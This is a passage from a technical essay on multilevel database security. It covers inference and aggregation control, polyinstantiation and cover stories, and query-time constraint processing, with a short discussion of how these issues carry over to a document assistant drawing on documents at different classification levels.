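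Marks raised a related concern in Notargiacomo's volume. When officials first classify a fact, they check that people cannot easily derive it from unclassified information. If a designer later classifies more data to close a channel, perhaps no one has checked that data in the same way. Where the staff work, for example, might be obvious to anyone who sees them leave for the airport.

Some data is already public, and law or national policy requires other data to be public. In the example above, raising the client sites table to HIGH had the lowest cost, but if the client gives the address of its test range on its website, the upgrade inconveniences Acme's staff without hiding the address. The designer should then rule out that upgrade, which leaves postings and project locations, at a cost of 5. Hinke and Delugach conclude that if every step of an inference is common knowledge, the fact cannot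 be protected, except perhaps with a cover story, which gives LOW users a false or partial account.

### Channels that depend on the stored data

A search of the schema cannot find inference channels that exist only because of the current records. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, from the University of California, Davis, gives the example of job titles and salaries. A designer cannot declare that title determines salary, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts. But everyone in a lower-ranking job, such as technician, may earn the same, and then one technician's salary reveals every other technician's.

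The SRI team recognised this limitation of DISSECT and gave further examples in the IFIP volume. If the flight and mission tables are in the same order, a user can match them row by row even if the tables share no column. If a new row appears in both tables whenever someone schedules a flight, a user who checks them regularly can match the new rows.

The Davis researchers developed algorithms to detect five types of inference: unique characteristic, logical implication, complementary, overlapping and functional dependency. The desert client's address seems to be a case of unique characteristic. The system audits users' queries and the answers together while the database is in use. The researchers did not try to detect every inference, because the general problem is NP-complete. They aimed to make attacks harder, so that an attacker would need more queries and be more likely to trigger software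 that looks for unusual behaviour. They thought detection could be practical if users retrieve only a small part of the database.

### What the tools need, and what documents lack

All the tools for checking designs rely on information that someone has prepared. Second-path analysis needs a schema for the links it follows. DISSECT also needs declared types to identify columns that contain the same kind of thing. AERIE needs a list of protected facts, but Binns's method and DISSECT don't need a separate list because the HIGH labels in the schema show which relationships to protect.

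If Acme keeps its records as ordinary text documents, it has no schema, no declared types, and no foreign key connecting a project with its staff. One document may mention "the desert range" and another "the client's northern test site", with nothing to declare that these are the same place. Labels on documents are also less informative than labels on tables. A HIGH label on the sponsorship table shows that the link between project and client is secret, but a HIGH label on a 30-page contract does not show which sentences are sensitive. Acme could list the protected facts in its documents, as AERIE requires for a database, but a person or program would still have to read the documents and work out how the people, places and projects in them are connected.

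## When a collection is more sensitive than its items

Officials sometimes classify a collection because of what its items show together, even though each item is harmless by itself. An official who marks a whole contract HIGH, for example, may not have any one sentence in mind. This is the aggregation problem, and it takes two forms.

In data association, the link between different items is sensitive, such as the link between an Acme project and its sponsor, or between an employee's name and salary. In cardinal aggregation, the items are all of the same kind, and the collection is sensitive because of how many there are. At Acme, for example, anyone may look up one employee's degree and subject, but the full list has a higher classification because it could reveal which critical technologies Acme works on.

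According to Ashby and colleagues, a data association rule prevents direct disclosure, since the link is itself the protected fact, while a cardinal rule usually prevents an inference. Acme has no reason to hide its staff's degrees for their own sake, but it wants to hide a fact that the list doesn't state and that someone could infer from it.

In 1989 Teresa Lunt of SRI set two conditions for an aggregation problem. The collection must be classified higher than each fact in it, and higher than every smaller collection taken from it. T. Y. Lin quotes these conditions in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, the workshop volume Lunt edited in 1990. Only the smallest sensitive collections meet the second condition. Suppose a telephone book has 1,000 entries and any set of more than 300 is HIGH. The whole book does not meet the second condition, because any 999 of its entries are also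 HIGH. Only the sets of exactly 301 entries meet it, and there are more than 10²⁶⁰ of those. A designer can list sensitive pairs of columns, but has to state a size limit for the telephone book because there are too many sets to list.

### Putting the sensitive link in its own table

For data associations, Denning and Lunt both proposed keeping the linked pairs in a separate table with a higher label. Acme does this for its sponsors and for salaries, so its employee table has no salary column. Users can still read the names, and the system automatically gives the higher label to any answer that draws on the linking table. Ashby and colleagues conclude that database design can already solve this half of the aggregation problem.

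Denning and colleagues were more cautious. They thought the design suited links between two different things, such as flights and cargo, but often failed for two properties of the same thing. Suppose a table gives the longitude and latitude of several sites. Either coordinate alone is SECRET, but the two together are TOP SECRET. The designer could move the longitudes to a separate table and make their link to the sites TOP SECRET, but then a user with a SECRET clearance could no longer look up a site's longitude, although the rule allows it. Similarly, separating Acme's salaries from names also separates them from job titles, so users without clearance for the salary table cannot find out what engineers earn, even if nobody minds their knowing.

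For these cases, Denning and colleagues would keep both coordinates at the higher level and have a trusted program release one of them. They require a proof that the released data reveals little enough about the whole. That proof would have to cover repeated requests, since a user could otherwise ask for the longitude one day and the latitude the next.

A link between two different things can also leak if the designer hides too little of it. Suppose that the flights and the items in the cargo database are SECRET but the link between them is TOP SECRET. Denning and colleagues show that making only the item numbers in the cargo lists TOP SECRET does not protect the link if the lists still show quantities and total weights. A user can divide a total of 2,000 kilograms by a quantity of 40, look for an item that weighs 50 kilograms, and probably identify the cargo. The designer has to make the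 whole linking table TOP SECRET.

Lin points out that giving a table of names and salaries a higher label stops the data from flowing to LOW users, but they may still infer which salary belongs to whom. For example, they could use start dates to match a colleague with a salary.

A company without a multilevel database can use ordinary permissions to restrict who can read the linking table. Ashby and colleagues warn that this is weaker, because anyone who can read the table can pass on its contents. Separating tables also doesn't limit how much of each table someone can read. Keeping the budget apart from sales figures stops a budget clerk from combining the two, but the clerk can still read the entire budget.

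Sometimes only a few links between items are sensitive. In an example from Denning and colleagues, a cartographer, a driver and an explosives expert all work on a project called Special Deliveries. Most information about employees and projects is CONFIDENTIAL, but these three assignments together might reveal the project's mission. The database can store those three rows as SECRET and leave the other assignments CONFIDENTIAL. But someone has to notice the combination first and check again whenever staff change projects.

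### Lin's method for overlapping collections

Labelling all three rows SECRET may be more than the rule requires, since a reader who cannot see one of them no longer has the full combination. Restricting fewer items matters more when there are many sensitive collections and some items belong to several of them. Lin devised a method for this. A security officer identifies the items that could be removed from each collection, and the method finds a set of items to restrict so that no complete collection remains LOW. Ashby and colleagues illustrate it with ten items and four sensitive collections:

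- {A, B, C}
- {A, C, F}
- {D, F, Y, Z}
- {E, F, G, H}

Making F HIGH breaks the last three collections. That leaves {A, B, C}, and making any one of its items HIGH breaks it. Ashby and colleagues list two solutions, A and F or C and F, but B and F also works. B appears in one collection while A and C each appear in two, but this makes no difference once F is HIGH. Every two-item solution includes F, because F is the only item that the last two collections share. Without F, the officer has to restrict at least three items.

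The owner of the data can then choose between A, B and C according to which one LOW users need least. The owner could instead leave only A and F LOW and make the other eight items HIGH. This is just as secure, because none of the collections consists of A and F alone, and it might be preferable if LOW users needed those two items most.

Choosing which items to restrict resembles choosing which tables to raise to break several inference paths, and it depends on similar assumptions. Someone has to list the sensitive collections, and LOW users must not be able to infer the restricted items from the unrestricted ones.

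Lin also considers collections that become more sensitive in stages. Suppose that six items are individually UNCLASSIFIED, but the first two together are CONFIDENTIAL, the first four are SECRET and all six are TOP SECRET. His procedure finds the smallest sensitive collection, treats it as a single item, and repeats this with the enlarged collections. The database ends up with one TOP SECRET item made up of all six. A security officer or a special program then has to approve the release of any part of it, including single items that were originally UNCLASSIFIED. Lin concedes that this might not be very satisfactory.

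Lin also points out that someone who knows every word of a thousand-word message, but only in alphabetical order, may not know what it says. This observation is more relevant to text than to tables. His method treats a collection as an unordered set, so he left such cases for later work.

Lin's method deals with data associations, but the same reasoning shows how much data must be restricted to enforce a limit on numbers with labels alone. If any 301 of the 1,000 telephone entries are HIGH together, at least 700 entries must be labeled HIGH to keep a LOW user from reading 301. Ashby and colleagues list this as a possible technique, with the drawback that LOW users lose access to data that is harmless by itself.

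### What a limit on numbers protects

The standard example of cardinal aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues object that this rule does not specify what the agency wants to hide. They suggest it could be the number of people who work in each part of the agency, the total number of employees, who its special employees are, or what special skills it has.

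These possibilities call for different protection, and a limit of 300 entries doesn't suit any of them well. If the agency wants to hide the size of each unit, 50 entries from one unit could do more harm than 300 from all over the agency. If it wants to hide its total size, a few entries might be enough to reveal it, because extension numbers that run from 1000 to 8999 suggest a large staff. If it wants to hide the identity of a particular employee, a single entry could reveal it.

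The second example is a list of US Army organisations. Information about each organisation is unclassified, even if its mission is classified, but the full list is classified. Ashby and colleagues suppose that this is to keep the Army's fighting capability secret. A list of just the combat units would disclose that capability to anyone who knows what each type of unit can do, which is unclassified and available elsewhere. A reader might also be able to work it out from a list of communications units, and perhaps from other selections. Ashby and colleagues say that it is difficult to get anyone to decide how many organisations a list can include and still be unclassified. This is understandable, since the answer depends on which organisations are listed.

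The purpose is clearest in the third example, reports of failed circuits in a communications network. The failure of one circuit is not sensitive, but a list of all the current failures is. An adversary who has the full list may be able to see that part of the network temporarily depends on a single circuit, and attack it. Ashby and colleagues say an adversary cannot mount an effective attack with only one or two failures, but this also depends on which circuits have failed. Suppose three circuits connect two bases. If two of them fail, someone who learns this and knows the layout can tell that all traffic between the bases now goes through the third. Yet 50 failures in different places might leave no weak point at all. The information also stops being sensitive once the circuits are working again.

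Acme's rule about degrees has the same difficulty, even though its purpose is explicit. Ashby and colleagues ask how many employees' records it takes to reveal a critical technology, and whether the rule should cover everyone on a project, ten employees or ten per cent of them. The records of three specialists in the same rare subject on one project could be enough to reveal the technology, while those of 300 accountants would not be.

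Some researchers consider cardinal rules fundamentally unsound, a view that Ashby and colleagues attribute to Catherine Meadows. They add that it is not surprising if no one has found an effective way to enforce an unsound policy. Because a cardinal rule lets users read each item, they may also be able to put together the forbidden collection without anyone noticing.

The practical reply to this charge is that an organisation cannot treat every failed circuit as a secret, because it has to tell repairers about the failure. Similarly, the Army needs to refer to its own units in unclassified documents. Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal rules to this conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outside organisations, often using mostly unclassified information. This conflict explains why organisations want such rules, but it does not really answer the charge, because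 it gives no reason to think the danger begins at the limit a rule sets.

### Enforcing a limit

One way to enforce a limit is to classify the whole telephone book and release entries one at a time. Denning and colleagues note that agencies handle the printed book this way. A caller asks the operator for one person's number, and the operator can check that the caller at least knows the person's name and workplace. The operator may also notice if somebody calls too often. But neither an operator nor an official who downgrades database entries one by one can keep up with a large number of requests.

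Another way, which Ashby and colleagues trace to Lunt, is to divide the data into blocks. If any collection of more than 300 out of 1,000 entries is sensitive, the designer makes ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open only three. Nobody can then read more than 300 entries, and the system doesn't have to keep a record of what anyone has read. But three blocks chosen at random have a 70% chance of leaving out a particular entry that a user needs. The blocks also need maintenance, because if each grows to 110 entries, three of them exceed the limit. Four users with different blocks can also read all 1,000 entries between them.

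A system can also limit how many entries each query returns. This does little to stop a user who keeps querying, because ordinary views don't take earlier queries into account. An administrator can check the audit records afterwards for users who have collected too much. Ashby and colleagues doubt that an administrator would have the time or ability to spot a subtle attempt, and a determined user can avoid detection by collecting the data slowly.

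A better approach is to count what each user has received over time. Denning and colleagues proposed aggregation constraints, which are rules that specify which columns and how many rows make up a sensitive collection. In their example, the collection is any ten or more complete rows of the flights table. The rule applies to the user Smith individually and to the users Jones and Young jointly, so Jones and Young cannot get around it by dividing the rows between them. But no rule covers Smith and Jones together. Only complete rows count, so Smith may retrieve any number of flight numbers and destinations if he leaves out the other columns. Denning and colleagues also suggest that records might stop counting after a time, which would suit the circuit failures. They acknowledge that such rules give little protection against collusion or against malicious programs that run with a user's permissions.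 Honeywell's LOCK Data Views also used aggregation constraints, together with a record of past queries.

(The Chinese Wall policy of Brewer and Nash, which stops a consultant from advising one company after seeing a competitor's confidential data, also depends on what a person has already read. But it is not an aggregation rule, because it does not treat the collection as more sensitive than its parts.)

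According to Ashby and colleagues, tracking everything each user had seen once seemed an insurmountable task. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) developed a method that tracks only the data that bears on specified secrets. The designer defines each secret as a view of the database, such as all the employees in Building 1, and sets a threshold for how many of its rows a user may learn. The system records which of those rows each user has received, so a row requested twice counts only once toward the threshold.

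Suppose the limit is 300 rows and a user has already seen 280. The user's next query would return 40 rows, of which 15 are new. That would bring the total to 295, so the system answers. The query after that would return 10 new rows and bring the total to 305, so the system refuses. A system that added up the sizes of the answers would have refused the 40-row query, since 280 and 40 make 320.

Motro and colleagues designed the method to resist two kinds of evasion. A user might split a large request into many small ones, but the running total covers them all. A user might also ask for the same rows under a different description. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a query about Division A reveals employees in Building 1 without mentioning the building. The method counts those rows too, because it checks the contents of the answer rather than the wording of the query.

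A list of every row each user has seen could become very long. Marks, Motro and Jajodia (1996), in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, replaced the list with descriptions. For instance, if a user has seen the rows for the 140 engineers in Building 1, the system could store "engineers in Building 1" instead of 140 separate entries.

The 1994 method works only if the database consists of a single table. Each query and each secret must also be defined by picking columns and selecting rows with conditions such as "building = 1" joined by "and". The method's developers conjectured that they could remove these restrictions. As it stands, the method could protect a telephone book but not Acme's database, where the revealing queries join several tables. Documents have no rows to count, which makes it harder to keep a similar record for a document assistant.

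Accurate counting also does not make the limit more meaningful. Since each secret is a view, the agency could set a lower threshold for the staff of a small, sensitive unit than for the whole book, but it would first have to decide what it was trying to hide. If the system counts each user's entries separately, four people with a limit of 300 each can still obtain all 1,000 entries by taking 250 each.

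### Compilations and mosaics in American law

American classification rules address the same problem as "compilation." Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship between them. This link must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

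Like Lunt's conditions, this test requires the collection to be sensitive in a way that its parts are not. It depends on what the collection reveals, not how many items it contains. To classify a telephone book under this test, an official would have to identify something that the book reveals and the single entries do not. Ashby and colleagues thought the agency had left this unclear.

A looser version of the argument appears in disputes over the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request records from US federal agencies. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, an agency may refuse to release a record that is harmless by itself because it could reveal something sensitive to an adversary who combines it with other information. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold the names of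 people detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government had argued that a full list could help terrorist groups work out the course of the investigation.

David Pozen examined such cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2005). He accepts that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous in combination, but objects to how agencies and courts have used this idea, especially after 2001. He considers many mosaic claims unfalsifiable because an agency can nearly always say that some adversary might hold the missing pieces, and neither the requester nor the judge can show otherwise. He also argues that these claims conflict with the Act's purpose and make it easy for agencies to withhold too much, and he wants courts to examine them more closely.

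Anyone with the records can check whether a user has exceeded a limit of 300 telephone entries. A mosaic claim can be harder to check because it may not specify a number or the other pieces of information. If an agency had to name the fact that the combination would reveal, as the 2009 order requires for compilations, a judge could ask whether the record helps reveal that fact and whether the fact is already public.

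## Polyinstantiation and cover stories

A database can reveal a hidden record by rejecting a new one. Suppose a table lists starships by name, with the objective and destination of each, and the only record for a ship called Voyager is classified HIGH. A LOW user, who can't see that record, tries to add a ship called Voyager. Names are the primary key and must be unique, so an ordinary database would reject the new record, and the user would learn that a hidden record for Voyager exists.

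The refusal could also serve as a covert channel if a HIGH program added and deleted the record while a LOW program kept testing the name. Smith and Winslett (1992) point out in *Entity Modeling in the MLS Relational Model* that any information visible at HIGH could leak this way.

If the database accepted the new record and overwrote the HIGH one, LOW users would destroy HIGH data without knowing it. SeaView instead kept both records. It made the label part of the key, so Voyager at LOW and Voyager at HIGH have different keys. The name alone is only the apparent key. The project coined the term polyinstantiation for keeping several records with the same apparent key at different security levels.

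### A LOW insert and a HIGH update

In the workshop volume that Burns edited, Jajodia and Sandhu use a starship table much like this one, shown as a HIGH user sees it:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | LOW |
| Voyager | Spying | Mars | HIGH |

A LOW user sees only the Enterprise. When that user adds a Voyager that will explore Talos, the database accepts it.

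A HIGH user then changes the Enterprise's destination to Rigel, which is HIGH information. The system can't write Rigel into the LOW record, because the \*-property forbids it. If the system raised the whole record to HIGH, the Enterprise would disappear from the LOW user's view, which would itself be a clue. Refusing the change would leak nothing, since HIGH users may see the LOW record, but they would then have nowhere to store the real destination. The system therefore leaves the LOW record alone and adds a HIGH one. The LOW user now sees:

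| Starship | Objective | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos |
| Voyager | Exploration | Talos |

The HIGH user sees:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | LOW |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Rigel | HIGH |
| Voyager | Exploration | Talos | LOW |
| Voyager | Spying | Mars | HIGH |

### How versions multiply

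The two Enterprise records describe one ship. The two Voyager records probably describe different ships, because the LOW user chose the name without knowing that it was in use. A database can show this difference if it labels individual values rather than whole rows. The name Voyager is LOW in one record and HIGH in the other, so the record as a whole is polyinstantiated. The name Enterprise is LOW in both records and only the destination has two versions, so only that attribute is polyinstantiated. The National Computer Security Center (1996), in *Polyinstantiation Issues in Multilevel Secure Database Management Systems*, reports that every multilevel database product evaluated by then labelled only whole rows.

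Labelling individual values can create records that nobody entered. Suppose LOW users believe that the Enterprise is exploring Talos, and a HIGH user records that it is really spying at Rigel. SeaView's original rules treated this as a multivalued dependency and combined every objective with every destination, so the HIGH user would see four missions: exploring Talos, exploring Rigel, spying at Talos and spying at Rigel.

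If four ranked levels each have their own objective and destination for the ship, users see 1, 4, 9 and 16 missions, from the lowest level to the highest. In the worst case, the number of versions visible at the top level is Lᵏ, where L is the number of levels and k is the number of non-key attributes. With five such attributes instead of two, users at that level could see 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of one ship.

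### The dispute over meaning

Researchers disagreed about what a HIGH user should make of two versions. *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1992) describes two extreme positions. Some researchers considered polyinstantiation incompatible with integrity and wanted to prevent it whatever the consequences, while others considered it inevitable in a multilevel database. The paper compares this disagreement to the 1970s dispute over the "goto" statement, which makes a program jump to another point in its code. Using goto indiscriminately caused trouble, but so did banning it completely.

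Jajodia and Sandhu's relational model dropped SeaView's rule about combinations, so a HIGH user could add the spying mission at Rigel without creating two others. The table could then contain the LOW mission with any subset of the three HIGH missions, which makes eight possible tables. Four of these have more than one HIGH mission for the same ship, and Sandhu and Jajodia admit that these are confusing if the LOW version is meant to be a cover story. Their 1992 design therefore allows only one record per ship at each level. An attribute has two versions only if a HIGH user explicitly asks for them.

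Smith and Winslett objected that earlier researchers, including Jajodia and Sandhu, had adjusted the rules of their models without settling what the records meant. In their example, one record shows the Enterprise exploring Vulcan, and a record at a higher level shows it on a diplomatic mission to Romulus. If a user cleared for both asks for the ship's destination, the answer could be Romulus or both places. A series of queries could even combine the objective from one record with the destination from the other, showing the Enterprise exploring Romulus, which nobody at either level believes.

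They proposed treating each level as an ordinary database of what its users believe. HIGH users can see what LOW users believe without believing it themselves, and users can change records only at their own level. A ship's name and the label on that name together identify it. The two Enterprise records are therefore different beliefs about one ship, while the two Voyagers are different ships. If HIGH users discover that the two Voyagers are one ship, they can change the label on the name in their own record to LOW. Users can also specify whose beliefs a query is about, so a HIGH user can ask where LOW users think the Enterprise is going.

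This makes the meaning of each record much clearer, although it doesn't guarantee that the HIGH belief is true. It also makes extra work, because HIGH users who agree with a LOW record must enter their own version for it to count as their belief. If they copy a value and LOW users later correct it, the copy goes out of date. Chen and Sandhu's 1995 model avoids this by letting a HIGH record borrow values from a LOW one, so that corrections carry over automatically.

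In a prototype, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command used a simpler rule, which treated Secret data as more accurate than unclassified data. Chip Paradise of MITRE describes the prototype in the volume edited by Burns. In one example, a mission's unclassified destination is Tel Aviv and its Secret destination is Baghdad. A cleared user sees a single record, in which Baghdad replaces Tel Aviv and each value has its own label.

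This works only if the levels have a fixed order and the higher-level data is more accurate. Someone cleared for cargo information may know more about a flight's freight but less about its route than someone cleared for destinations. Cholvy and Cuppens therefore proposed a separate order of preference for each topic.

### The cost to integrity

An ordinary database aims to give one consistent account of the world. A polyinstantiated database can be consistent only within each level, and ordinary mistakes add further versions. In an example from the National Computer Security Center, an operator receives Secret information that the Enterprise will go on a spying mission but enters it as Top Secret by mistake. A second operator enters the mission's destination, Rigel, as Secret. Meanwhile, an uncleared user registers a supply ship called Defiant, unaware that a secret warship has the same name.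 A commander with full access then sees:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Spying | Talos | TOP SECRET |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Rigel | SECRET |
| Defiant | Repair | Talos | SECRET |
| Defiant | (blank) | Talos | UNCLASSIFIED |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | UNCLASSIFIED |

If an enemy attacks Talos, the commander needs to know which ships are nearby. The Enterprise is actually spying at Rigel, but none of its three records lists both spying and Rigel. Preferring the highest label would put it at Talos. The two Defiants are different ships, but the table doesn't show this either.

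Administrators have to find and remove unwanted versions, and the Informix and Sybase products of the time had no tools for this. In both products, the label was always part of the key, so customers couldn't turn polyinstantiation off. In one of its two operating modes, Oracle let customers choose whether to use it for each table, but turning it off brought back the original leak.

### Reserved keys and "restricted" values

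According to Sandhu and Jajodia, polyinstantiation can no longer be prevented safely once a LOW user tries to insert a name that exists at HIGH, because refusing the name sacrifices secrecy and accepting it sacrifices integrity. The British SWORD project sacrificed service instead, by forbidding all further insertions into a table once it contained a HIGH key.

The designer can avoid this choice by reserving keys in advance. For example, LOW ships could have names beginning with A to E, leaving the rest of the alphabet for higher levels. The system would then refuse a LOW ship called Voyager whether or not a HIGH Voyager existed, so the refusal would reveal nothing about the hidden records. The designer could also keep HIGH ships in a separate table, or have someone with a HIGH clearance make all insertions and ask LOW users to choose another name if there is a conflict. This last option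 leaks a little information, but a person controls the leak.

Reserved keys don't help when a ship known to both HIGH and LOW users has a different destination at each level. In that case, Jajodia and Sandhu use the special value "restricted". A HIGH user logs in at LOW and replaces Talos with "restricted", which stops LOW users from changing the destination. The user then logs in at HIGH and enters Rigel. LOW users can infer that the Enterprise has a classified destination, but only because a cleared person decided to let them know. A malicious program couldn't send signals this way unless it could influence that person's decisions.

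Eizenberg and Yazdanian, in the volume edited by Burns, describe this as a choice about what users may know about their own ignorance. If the system shows "restricted", LOW users know that there is something they are not allowed to know, whereas polyinstantiation conceals even that. Eizenberg and Yazdanian ask whether this is acceptable, since users below the top level cannot be sure the data is true and know only that "these are the facts I am supposed to believe".

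### Why cover stories need true details

Some secrets require concealing that there is a secret. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of a flight from Roswell to Area 51 with a Top Secret cargo of alien spacecraft debris. The ground crew have only a Secret clearance, but they know the cargo's size and weight and may watch the loading. If the cargo field is blank, they may become curious and guess that the cargo is Top Secret. The database therefore shows them a cover story that the cargo is weather balloon debris.

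Garvey and Lunt studied cover stories in 1991. Abductive reasoning that finds inference channels can also help create a cover story, by finding a harmless explanation for what LOW users can observe. They recognised that a cover story fails if users have enough other data to work out the truth, and that the designer then needs more cover stories to block those inferences. Some researchers thought that cover stories were the only good reason for polyinstantiation. Others thought it was a poor technique even for that, because accidental polyinstantiation can look like a cover story. *Cover Story Management* (2014) also describes polyinstantiation as ambiguous and proposes another way to represent cover stories.

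A cover story usually has to contain some truth. Binns (1992) points out in *Inference and Cover Stories* that if Smith is secretly a radar technician, "Jones is an engineer" doesn't hide it, because the story has to be about Smith. Other details may also need to be correct, since a user who notices one false detail may doubt the rest and look for the answer elsewhere. Users may also need accurate details for their work. For instance, airlift planners without a Secret clearance have to know that a plane is on a mission, or they might schedule it for another.

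These true details can expose the secret. In Binns's main example, an organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian, which is CONFIDENTIAL. Its UNCLASSIFIED record gives the specialty only as "Language", but includes the correct telephone number. Two other UNCLASSIFIED tables complete the inference:

1. XYZ's record gives its number as 555-1234.
2. The phone book lists Smith at that number.
3. The education table shows that Smith studied Russian.

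The cover story supplies the first link in this second path from XYZ to its specialty, because without the UNCLASSIFIED record an uncleared user wouldn't have XYZ's number. One employee's education is weak evidence, but several employees with the same specialty would be stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the example, in the volume edited by Burns, Binns adds that a cover of "Maintenance" would be worse, because a user who found Russian specialists there would learn both the specialty and that XYZ was hiding it.

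Binns distinguishes this from cases where the cover story supplies none of the clues. For example, one record describes a flight as a supply mission taking medicine to Europe, but three other tables connect the flight to its pilot, the pilot to an organisation, and the organisation to reconnaissance. Those tables would expose the true mission even without the cover story. For XYZ, Binns would have a tool warn the person writing the cover story that the telephone number is dangerous and needs its own cover. But anyone who dialled a false number would soon discover that it was wrong.

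Readers can identify the paper's own author by a second path. The National Security Agency removed the author's name from the copy it released in 2011, but the contents page of the IFIP volume lists the same title with Binns's name.

### Conflicting versions in an assistant's sources

Suppose Acme adopts a cover story for its desert project. A LOW project summary describes tests of a survey camera for a mapping company. The HIGH contract shows that the project is really testing a missile sensor for the client with the desert site. When a HIGH user asks what the project is for and who is paying, a document assistant with access to both documents could put passages from each into the model's input. The model might then answer that the mapping company is paying for missile sensor tests. Like the Enterprise exploring Romulus, that answer combines parts of two versions into something nobody believes.

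The database remedies depend on knowing that two records describe the same thing. Acme's documents have no shared key, and the contract may refer to the project by a codename, so software can't easily tell that one document is the cover story for the other. Acme could add a HIGH note to the contract that identifies the summary as a cover story, and the assistant could show the label of each claim's source. An answer that names the real client is still incomplete without the cover story, because the user could contradict that story when talking to LOW colleagues.

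For a LOW user, the permission check removes the contract and leaves the summary. The assistant then names the mapping company as the sponsor, and its input may contain nothing that suggests otherwise. Acme intended this, but the false name may also end up in budgets and reports that the assistant helps to write. If Acme stores those reports, the assistant may later retrieve them, and they would seem to confirm the summary. The assistant might instead retrieve LOW travel claims that show the project's staff at the desert client's site, and point out that these don't fit the summary, in which case the cover story would have drawn attention to the secret.

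These risks follow from how document assistants work, but they are not experimental findings. Only testing a particular model on documents like these would show how often it blends two versions, gives only one or reports the conflict.

### Refusing or deceiving

The assistant can instead tell LOW users that it can't disclose the sponsor. They can then avoid relying on a false name and ask someone with the authority to help. If employees know that the assistant sometimes repeats cover stories, they also have reason to doubt everything else it tells them. For most office secrets, such as salaries, people already know that the information exists, so a cover story would add little protection.

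However, a refusal can reveal information. If the assistant names the sponsor of every project except one, users learn which project is sensitive and may investigate it. The airlift prototype had a similar problem with deletions. If a mission had both an unclassified and a Secret record, the system refused to let an uncleared user delete the unclassified one, and the user could infer that the Secret one existed. The prototype's developers accepted this as an interim solution.

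Acme could instead refuse to name the sponsor of any project to LOW users. As with the reserved starship names, the refusal wouldn't depend on the hidden fact, so it would reveal nothing about which projects are sensitive. But LOW users would lose the names of ordinary sponsors, which they may need for their work. The assistant would also have to refuse indirect questions, such as which client's site a project team visits most often. Researchers have studied lying and refusal as formal policies for answering queries, but Acme would still have to decide whether the secret's existence needs protection. If it does, and LOW users can't do without the other sponsors' names, a cover story may be the only option.

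## Controlling inference while queries are answered

A system can also leave its labels unchanged and check each query as it arrives, taking into account what users have already learned. More data can then stay LOW, because the system withholds an item only when someone could combine it with earlier answers to infer protected data. Thuraisingham, Ford and colleagues argue in *System for multilevel secure database management using a knowledge base* that a database needs such checks however well it is labelled, because users keep learning more and it is not feasible to redesign or relabel the database each time.

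### MITRE's constraint processor

The system they describe, developed at MITRE, applies security constraints, which are rules that give data a security level. It has nine types of constraint, including these four:

- Simple constraints label a whole column.
- Content-based constraints label a value according to what the row contains.
- Association-based constraints label two or more columns taken together.
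- Release-based constraints label data according to what the system has already released.

The patent's main example is a database of ships. With invented entries, it might contain these rows:

| Number | Ship | Captain | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comet | Jones | 7 |
| 2 | Falcon | Smith | 7 |
| 3 | Heron | Patel | 10 |
| 4 | Osprey | Reed | 8 |

A ship's name is SECRET if its captain is Smith and TOP SECRET if its assignment is number 10. Ship names and captains taken together are SECRET. Anything else is UNCLASSIFIED. Suppose an uncleared user asks for the names of all the ships:

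1. The processor consults the constraints, the answers it has already released to uncleared users, and any facts about the outside world that its knowledge base holds for that level.
2. It rewrites the query to ask only for ships whose captain is not Smith and whose assignment is not 10. This step is called query modification.
3. The database runs the new query and returns Comet and Osprey.
4. The processor records that it has released these two names.

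Later an uncleared user, not necessarily the same one, asks for the captains' names. If the system returned them all in the same order as the ships, a user could match the two lists. The processor therefore uses the ship numbers to find the captains whose ships it has already named, Jones and Reed, and removes them from the answer. This step is called response sanitisation.

The user receives the names Smith and Patel. The processor has not given anyone a ship's name together with its captain, but anyone who sees both answers and knows how the processor works can tell that Smith and Patel command the ships whose names it withheld. The patent also describes a stricter constraint, under which releasing any ship's name makes the whole captain column SECRET. That would prevent this inference, but after a single request for ship names, uncleared users could no longer get any captain's name.

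Participants at the 1989 workshop that Lunt summarised generally agreed that content-based constraints, which depend on data values, are unsound for mandatory labels. Suppose salaries above $75,000 are SECRET, lower ones are unclassified, and everyone gets a ten per cent raise. An employee who earned $70,000 now earns $77,000. Applying the rule removes the employee from the unclassified salary table, which lets uncleared users see that something has changed, but leaving the employee in the table breaks the rule. Similarly, if Smith took command of the Osprey, its name would be missing from the next list of ships.

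MITRE built prototypes of the processor and, in one of them, added it to Allbase, a Hewlett-Packard database. The processor could handle every type of constraint, but Ashby and colleagues say that checking them all during queries could affect response times. MITRE therefore moved some of the work to a separate program that assigned a security level to data as people entered it. If several constraints applied to an entry, the program used the highest level, and if none applied, it used the level at which the user had logged in. A design tool handled constraints on whole columns. MITRE also wrote modules to process constraints in a database spread over several sites. Ashby and colleagues give no timings to show how much these measures helped.

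### LOCK Data Views and its history files

Honeywell's LOCK Data Views recorded which files the system had used to answer queries from LOW users. Once LOW users had drawn on enough files to compromise protected data, the system could raise the level of the process making the query, the label of the result, or the label of the file the user was querying.

Suppose LOW users at Acme have read the project descriptions and one of them now queries the client addresses. Raising the label of the result withholds that answer. Raising the level of the process lets the query continue as a HIGH program, which cannot write what it finds into a LOW file. Raising the label of the file has the widest effect, because it hides the client addresses even from LOW users who have never looked at a project, and they would notice that the file had disappeared.

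The records are too coarse to distinguish a user who reads about a harmless project from one who reads about the desert project, because both draw on the same file. The system may therefore react to queries that reveal nothing. More detailed records would distinguish the two users but take up more space and need more analysis.

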